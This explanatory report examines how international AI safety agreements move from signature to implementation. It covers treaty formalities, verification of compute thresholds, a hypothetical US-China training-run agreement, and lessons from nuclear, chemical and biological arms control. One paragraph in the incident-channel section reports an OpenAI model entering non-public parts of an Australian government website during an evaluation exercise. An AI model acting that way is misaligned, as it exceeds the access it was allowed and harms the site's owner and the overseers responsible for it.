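# What happens after international AI safety agreements are signed

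## What does signing an AI agreement settle, and what does it leave open?

An international AI safety agreement is a deal between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, may develop or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments seek these deals because some of the dangers cross borders and because a country that holds back alone may fear that a rival will not. So far they have signed mostly declarations and voluntary commitments. Researchers have proposed much stricter arrangements, many modelled on treaties that limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

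Signing an AI agreement settles what the parties have promised each other, but leaves open whether the promise will ever take effect. Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show the difference. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that START I came into force in 1994 and let each country keep inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock. START II, its intended successor, never came into force.

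### From signature to expiry

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's 1980 edition of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains most of the common rules. States first agree on a text and sign it. For important treaties, signing usually records only an intention to join. A state formally consents to the treaty's obligations later by ratifying it, usually after approval at home. States can agree to skip ratification and let signature alone express consent, which is quicker and gives legislatures less say.

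Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". That standard is loose, and it applies only until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

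A treaty becomes legally binding on its parties when it enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, such as ratification by a given number of states, or by both states in a bilateral treaty. States may also agree to apply the treaty provisionally before then. After entry into force, there is a long implementation period in which governments pass laws, set up offices, submit their first declarations (formal statements of the items and activities the agreement covers) and receive inspectors.

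Technology changes during that time, so many agreements schedule reviews. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, hold conferences to discuss new science. A review may lead to an amendment, which changes the text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an amendment needs the same formalities as the original treaty, and the consent of every party unless the treaty provides otherwise. An agreement ends when its term runs out or the parties drop it, and a single party can withdraw earlier. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it.

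### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

An agreement is legally binding if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, whatever its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, according to the United Nations guide, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations.

A treaty binds the state under international law, so a new government inherits the obligations of the old one. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. An executive agreement binds the country internationally just as a treaty does, but has different approval requirements at home. Some executive agreements need only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, and *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) cites the 1972 SALT I limits on offensive weapons as an example. Presidents conclude others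 without any vote.

A political declaration creates no legal duty and rests only on leaders' word, but it can still be valuable. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow pledged in parallel, without a treaty, to pull back or destroy whole categories of short-range nuclear weapons, and Fella and colleagues credit those pledges with significant cuts. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that rivals have sometimes cooperated tacitly, with no formal agreement. But confidence in political pledges is hard to sustain without verification, and some measures are difficult to carry out without a legal basis. Foreign inspections of private data centres, for example, would probably need one.

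The US-China understandings on AI from autumn 2026 are political commitments of this sort. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in separate statements, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

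### Who watches, who judges, who punishes

People often use "verification" for everything that happens after signature. It helps to separate four jobs, because different people usually do them.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, through inspections, satellites, sensors or the party's own reports. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the rules. A formal finding of a violation is a further step, usually taken by governments because it has political consequences. Enforcement is any response to the violation.

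Iran's nuclear programme went through all four. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then visited and found violations. The agency's board of 35 member governments reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that each UN member had to put into practice through its own laws. Wasil and colleagues stress that the IAEA itself cannot punish anyone.

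Two-party agreements have no board or council above them. Under New START, the last of the US-Russian nuclear treaties, each government monitored the other, drew its own conclusions and decided how to respond. A joint commission handled compliance questions, meeting in private and deciding only by consensus. When Russia stopped admitting inspectors, the United States declared it non-compliant in January 2023 and revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. The table compares both models with the example agreement described in the rest of this section.

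| Job | Non-Proliferation Treaty | New START | Example agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | IAEA inspectors | Each side's inspectors and satellites | Data-centre operators keep records; a joint secretariat receives them |
| Verification | IAEA staff | Each government separately | The joint secretariat compares records with chip inventories |
| Finding of a violation | IAEA board | Each government; a joint commission discusses disputes | Parties define a serious breach beforehand; who applies the definition is open |
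| Enforcement | Security Council, then member states | Each government alone | Parties agree on consequences beforehand; who carries them out is open |

Someone else still has to check what a party declares. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point about current AI laws, under which developers report on their own systems. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of going without such checks. It has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union breached it with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

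### Why proposals count chips and computation

Inspectors need something to count, and most proposals for AI use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a developer builds a model from data. A compute threshold is the number of operations in one training run above which a rule applies. Covered chips are the advanced AI chips that parties must account for.

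Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give practical reasons for an agreement to focus on training runs and AI chips. The size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model, and the chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Negotiators could decide which chips to cover by separating AI chips from ordinary ones, as US export controls already do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the same approach in a far more restrictive plan, in which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of training.

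Mark Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run can also leave evidence before the model is finished, because it needs chips, power and coordination. By a rough calculation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster with a tenth as many chips would need most of a year.

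The proxy has weakened, however. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models the US company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms now produce much of the improvement that used to require extra computation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use 10^25 instead. Other measures also have faults. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on a model's skill at predicting text after its first stage of training.

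### An example agreement between the United States and China

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical US-China deal specific enough to test, which will serve as the example agreement. Daley leaves the threshold blank, so the example uses 10^26 operations. That figure is only an illustration, and the Claude models show that a real negotiator might well choose a lower one.

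The central rule is that neither country may allow a training run above 10^26 operations on covered chips unless it declares the run in advance and allows it to be monitored. Laboratories may train models of any size under these conditions.

Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

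Parts of the system for verifying a US-China agreement do not exist yet. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, judge in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available checking methods vary in maturity. Treating the agreement as a two-party matter is also a simplification, since other countries host relevant chips and cloud services and would have to cooperate. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* expects talks between the two governments to produce a looser, layered set of technical and political channels rather than a single arms control treaty.

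Daley says the design depends on both governments wanting warning of the other's progress enough to give warning of their own. He thinks this is plausible if both expect development to continue, if neither believes that a short lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and if the emergency spending forced by a surprise would outweigh the value of secrecy. If a large lead turns out to be decisive, the bargain fails, because the country ahead would have little reason to warn the country behind.

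Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. This objection is weaker against the example agreement than against a cap, because declaring a training run does not stop anyone from catching up. But it suggests that the condition could fail on either side, which even very good inspections would not fix.

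### What the two governments would still have to settle

Suppose both presidents signed this text tomorrow. Large runs would need advance notice, at least on paper, and the secretariat would have a mandate. A good deal would remain undecided:

- When do the duties begin? The US Senate might delay or refuse, and until ratification only the loose duty to respect the treaty's object and purpose would apply.
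- Who appoints, pays and directs the secretariat, and can one government's members block an inspection of their own country?
- How much may inspectors see? Records that reveal the size of a run may also show how a laboratory works, or how quickly a state can mobilise its chips.
- How small an undeclared run must the system be able to catch, how reliably and how fast? How should it count a run that several companies or sites share?
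- Who decides that a breach has occurred when the two parties disagree, and can a response come before someone has copied the finished model?
- Who may lower the threshold once better algorithms have made it obsolete? If every change counts as an amendment, each one could need fresh approval in both capitals.
- Which offices do the work at home? The Asia Society names eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety talks, from the foreign ministry to the army, and finds none clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.
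- How does a party leave, and what becomes of the records that the secretariat already holds?

Engineers can narrow some of these questions, but governments have to answer them. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one also gave the visitors a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

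## What has followed the AI agreements signed so far?

The AI agreements signed so far have led to summits, scientific reports and company safety policies. None provides for on-site inspections, and in most cases nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories kept their promises. The table lists the main agreements by date.

| Agreement | Main promise | Deadline | Result so far | Who checks |
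|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study AI risks together and meet again | Next summit in 2024 | Three more summits, a joint scientific report | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | 12 of 20 companies in a 2025 count | Nobody officially |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | None for joining | One ratification; not in force | National bodies and a conference of parties, later |
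| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Discuss risks, warn of incidents | November 2026 for the next talks | No public details of staffing | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing and incident alerts | None | Signatures | Nobody |
| US-China military understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions | None | Spoken accounts | Nobody |

### Bletchley, Seoul and the Paris Call

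The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union (EU) agreed at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to identify the risks of advanced AI together, support shared research and meet again the next year. These promises were easy to keep, and governments largely kept them. South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Experts from about 30 countries, including China, advised on an international scientific report on AI safety. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. But political agreement weakened. China attended the 2024 summit in Seoul but did not sign its ministerial statement, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement that closed the 2025 summit in Paris.

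At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies, later joined by four more, also pledged to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would name the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. One of the twelve, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished the document that August.

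Counting documents is a lenient test because the companies choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by publishing safety details of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model late. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and no official body had the authority to decide who was right. Parts of the pledge have since become law in some places. California, for example, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

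The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives outsiders even less to measure. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta have made separate voluntary commitments to the White House.

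### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI, but it does not bind anyone yet.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Under Article 30, the convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories, at least three of them member states, had ratified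 on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

Ratifying the convention required little of the EU. Hoxtell found that European officials knew during the negotiations that complying with the EU's AI Act would satisfy the convention. The EU's formal declaration confirms this, stating that the EU will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. No EU country is listed as a separate signatory. Joining could take much more work for a country without a similar law.

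The US Congress had not settled on an approach to AI, and the Biden administration wanted a treaty that would not get ahead of domestic policy. The United States pressed for high-level principles and for rules that covered only public uses of AI. Many European governments, including Germany's and France's, also preferred a loose text that many countries might join over a strict one with few members. Civil society groups warned that this would leave little more than a declaration of principles.

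Under the resulting compromise, parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but may choose how to deal with other private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to these other private actors, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

The convention also has large exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts most research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore carry out the kind of training run that the example agreement covers without triggering the convention's main duties.

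Hoxtell expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the treaty's effect, but also says the flexible text makes the treaty easier to join and adapt. It is still unproven that this flexibility will bring broad membership. Five countries from outside the Council of Europe have signed (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay), but none has ratified, and China has not signed.

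Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a conference, where they can discuss how to interpret the text, propose amendments and help settle disputes. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference will have no inspectors and no power to punish, so its influence will depend on how frankly governments report and how hard the others question them.

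### One US-China arrangement, two texts

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at their summit in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

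Each government then published its own summary. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI as the seventh of eight items.

The two passages on AI are nearly identical, as quotations in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. They differ in small ways:

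- **Name.** The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese ministry an "AI Dialogue".
- **Status.** In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese version they agreed on its establishment.
- **Date.** The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

"Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people, so a reader could easily mistake the scope of the American text. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry's English text never uses it. Such differences need not hamper an informal conversation, but they would cause serious problems in the example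 agreement, where who has broken the rules depends on the definition of a covered chip or a training run.

The gap between the accounts grew in November, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account, China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

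Even Bessent described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Without a written text, neither government can show the other which version it accepted.

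Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It had no verification either, but both governments included the same commitment in their written summaries.

### Does the incident channel work yet?

There is no public sign that either government has used the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what the other side should do after a warning. They may have settled some of this in private.

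The status of the dialogue is also unclear. Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's summary listed neither subject. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is uncertain whether that was the dialogue they had promised.

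An incident in June 2026 shows why the missing definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether Washington should have warned Beijing. The website belonged to a third country and the known damage was slight, but the model had gone somewhere it should not have. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

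Modest arrangements can still become useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries last. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks cooperation on AI might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could delay even that.

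### What becomes of agreements without inspections?

Older agreements without inspections have a mixed record. Much depends on whether each side can see for itself what the other is doing.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and expanded its weapons programme soon after signing it.

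Other governments did get a warning from an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In April 1979, spores escaped from a military site there and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992.

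Members tried to repair the convention. From 1987 they asked each other for yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but in most years fewer than half sent one. In 1995 negotiators started work on a more ambitious plan, a protocol with mandatory declarations, visits to facilities, investigations and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories. Supporters thought that imperfect checks would still have made cheating harder. Members have never agreed on a replacement.

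Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have taken a complaint under the treaty to the UN Security Council once. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes, and the Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement did much better without inspectors. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two navies agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. They would also exchange information about incidents through their attachés.

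They also agreed to meet every year. At these meetings, naval officers reviewed the past year's incidents in private, largely apart from their governments' wider disputes. The reviews continued even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other things may have contributed to the decline, and the agreement did not end every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

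These naval rules had advantages that the biological weapons ban lacked. Captains knew at once when their ships were in danger, and could usually identify the other vessel. Both navies wanted to avoid accidental collisions, and either could answer harassment in kind. A hidden weapons laboratory gives other governments no such evidence, and its owner may gain a great deal from secrecy.

The United States and China have had less success with a similar effort at sea. Their defence ministries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety. Chinese officers did not show up for a meeting in December 2020, and Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

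Crisis calls between the United States and China have also failed. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The equipment was not at fault, and a common explanation is that Chinese officers cannot speak freely until their political leaders have settled on a position. China has also objected that such lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to its coast. By contrast, American and Soviet leaders used the Washington-Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, to exchange messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

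The new AI channel could have the same problem. A Chinese official who receives a warning about an American model may need permission before replying, even while the model is still active. The US official may have even less information, because the company that built the model could be the only one that knows what happened. Regular practice, a written list of reportable incidents, named duty officers on each side and a yearly review of cases, like the one navies hold, would all help without requiring inspections.

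The example agreement needs more than that. A training run would be harder for the other country to notice than a warship, and one large data centre may look much like another from outside. The run would use far more equipment than a biological weapons laboratory, so investigators would have a better chance of finding it. But if the two governments relied only on each other's word, an undeclared run could stay hidden for as long as its owner kept it secret.

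## What has to happen before an agreement starts to work?

Setting up checks on compliance with an agreement takes time. Legislatures have to approve the text, governments have to hire and train inspectors, and the parties have to agree on which instruments inspectors may carry and how each party will report what it owns. The time this takes has varied greatly.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Main cause of the wait | What worked in the meantime |
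|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Senate questions about inspections | Mock inspections |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | The Soviet collapse left the weapons in four countries | The US inspection agency expanded |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Slow ratification | A preparatory commission |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Both sides largely kept to the limits until 1986 |
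| Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not yet | Nine required states have not ratified | A global monitoring network |

### Why the waits differed so much

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. In May 1988, Senate leaders delayed the debate until the two governments had resolved disagreements over inspection rights. But a Moscow summit was due at the end of the month, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 just before the summit began.

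START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, was delayed because the Soviet Union broke up within five months of the signing, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four countries agreed in May 1992 to become parties. Russia's parliament approved the treaty that November, but would not let it take effect until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine wanted security assurances and compensation first, and held out until November 1994.

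The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. It could have started in January 1995, but the 65th ratification came only in October 1996. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, were among the slowest to ratify. The Clinton administration called off a Senate vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose, and the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. Russia, which worried about the cost of destroying some 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, ratified in November 1997.

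An unrelated crisis prevented the ratification of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, and President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

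Only two countries would need to approve the example agreement, so it could take effect as quickly as the INF Treaty did. If it took as long as START I, its compute threshold could be out of date before anyone had applied it. Other countries that host covered chips could join later. If negotiators required a fixed list of those countries to join before the agreement took effect, any one of them could block it.

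### Setting up the checking body early

Countries that sign a large treaty often create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that gets the permanent organisation ready. It drafts manuals and declaration forms, chooses equipment and trains inspectors. The commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention started work in The Hague in February 1993, and inspectors made their first visits in June 1997, within weeks of the convention taking effect. Many member countries were less well prepared and missed the 30-day deadline for their first declarations.

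The Test Ban Treaty's commission (CTBTO) has been preparing in Vienna since 1996 for the treaty to take effect. Its stations monitor for underground and underwater explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. By June 2025 it had installed 301 of 321 planned stations (CTBTO, 2025). The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. CTBTO (2026) counts nuclear tests on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The monitoring network may be part of the reason, though the main nuclear powers had also announced their own halts to testing.

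But no country can demand an inspection under the treaty until it is in force. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported that about 250 experts, with about 150 tonnes of equipment, began a six-week practice inspection in Namibia in October 2026. Similar exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Waiting also costs money, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported European concern about a frozen budget and members behind on their payments.

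For the example agreement, a small preparatory team from both countries could write the secretariat's manuals and train its first staff while the legislatures deliberated. The two governments would have to give the team money and premises when they signed, since the secretariat would not yet exist.

### First declarations and baseline inspections

A baseline inspection checks a party's first declaration. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged updated figures on 1 June 1988, the day the treaty came into force. The figures covered the number, location, size and weight of each side's missiles and launchers, and came with a diagram of each site. The United States declared 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

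Baseline inspections had to take place between 30 and 90 days later. Both countries began on 1 July and finished by 29 August. American teams visited 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams visited 31 American ones. The inspectors' job was to confirm or correct the declared figures.

The two governments managed this because they had started early. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, before the Senate voted. The agency selected and trained 20 teams of up to ten members each, according to FAS's *First American Inspections*. The Soviet side held mock inspections and repaired living quarters for its visitors. Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes that the agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, so the United States was adding inspection staff while START I had not yet entered into force.

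The baseline gave both sides a total to count down from. The two declarations add up to 2,692 missiles, the same number the countries had destroyed by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

However, a baseline inspection cannot reveal what a party leaves out of its declaration. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Moscow had supplied them before signing and not mentioned them in the negotiations. Inspectors who visited only declared sites could not have found them.

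### Keeping the rules before ratification

Governments can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. The duties are binding while it lasts, but a state can normally end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally when it joined in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally took effect for Syria. Syria's hurried first declaration turned out to be incomplete.

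Iran's case shows how easily such an arrangement can end. In January 2016 Iran began provisionally applying a protocol that gave IAEA inspectors wider access, as part of a deal that eased sanctions. Iran had still not ratified the protocol when it stopped applying it in February 2021, almost three years after the United States abandoned the deal.

Washington and Moscow have also observed limits that were not legally in force. In 1972, they agreed to observe the SALT I limits on offensive weapons while they waited for formal acceptance. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* recounts that when those limits expired in 1977, each side announced that it would continue to honour them. They treated the unratified SALT II much the same way. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of several breaches and declared in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound. The United States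 exceeded one of the limits that November.

The SALT limits suited this kind of restraint because each government owned its weapons and could watch the other's by satellite. The example agreement is harder to apply early because private companies own most of the chips. If the companies cooperated, the two governments could start exchanging advance notice of large training runs on the day they signed. Compulsory records and inspections would probably have to wait for new laws.

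### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

Technical preparation can begin before negotiations do. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. They proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built it. After more meetings, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in 1973 that occasional gatherings would achieve nothing. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the participants, they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady programme of work.

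The Geneva disarmament conference created that body, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976. Its members did not have to agree on whether to ban nuclear tests. They had to specify which seismic stations a global network would need, how the stations would share data, and what data centres would do with it. They then ran three large trials:

- **1984.** Stations sent brief measurements of each tremor, mostly over communication links that belonged to the world's weather services.
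- **1991.** Stations sent full recordings of ground movement as well. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them.
- **1995 to 2000.** A single prototype centre in Arlington collected and processed data continuously, with more than 50 countries taking part.

When formal negotiations on the Test Ban Treaty began in 1994, much of the design already existed. In its 1996 report, the Group of Scientific Experts recommended that the third trial continue until the new preparatory commission could take over, so that the network would keep running. The commission's data centre in Vienna later received the trial's software.

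The scientists could practise on natural earthquakes, which gave away few military secrets, whereas a trial at a working AI data centre could expose a company's methods. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to run a harmless training job on a rented cluster and have American and Chinese engineers try to work out its size from agreed records. They could then repeat the trial with false records to see what they missed.

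Daley recommends joint testing of this kind before negotiating positions become fixed, but calls the Group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within an established arms control system. An AI version would need short cycles, and could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The trials should measure what a method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

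There is some demand for such work. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But good instruments alone won't secure ratification, as the Test Ban Treaty shows.

### A first inventory of covered chips

The example agreement depends on knowing roughly how many covered chips each country has and where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes methods for such a count. The treaty it proposes would ban large training runs altogether, but the methods would also work under the example agreement.

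Each government would first require operators to report their chips by type, number and location. It would then compare the reports with the sales records of chip makers, server companies and distributors. Satellite images and electricity use could point to large sites that nobody had reported.

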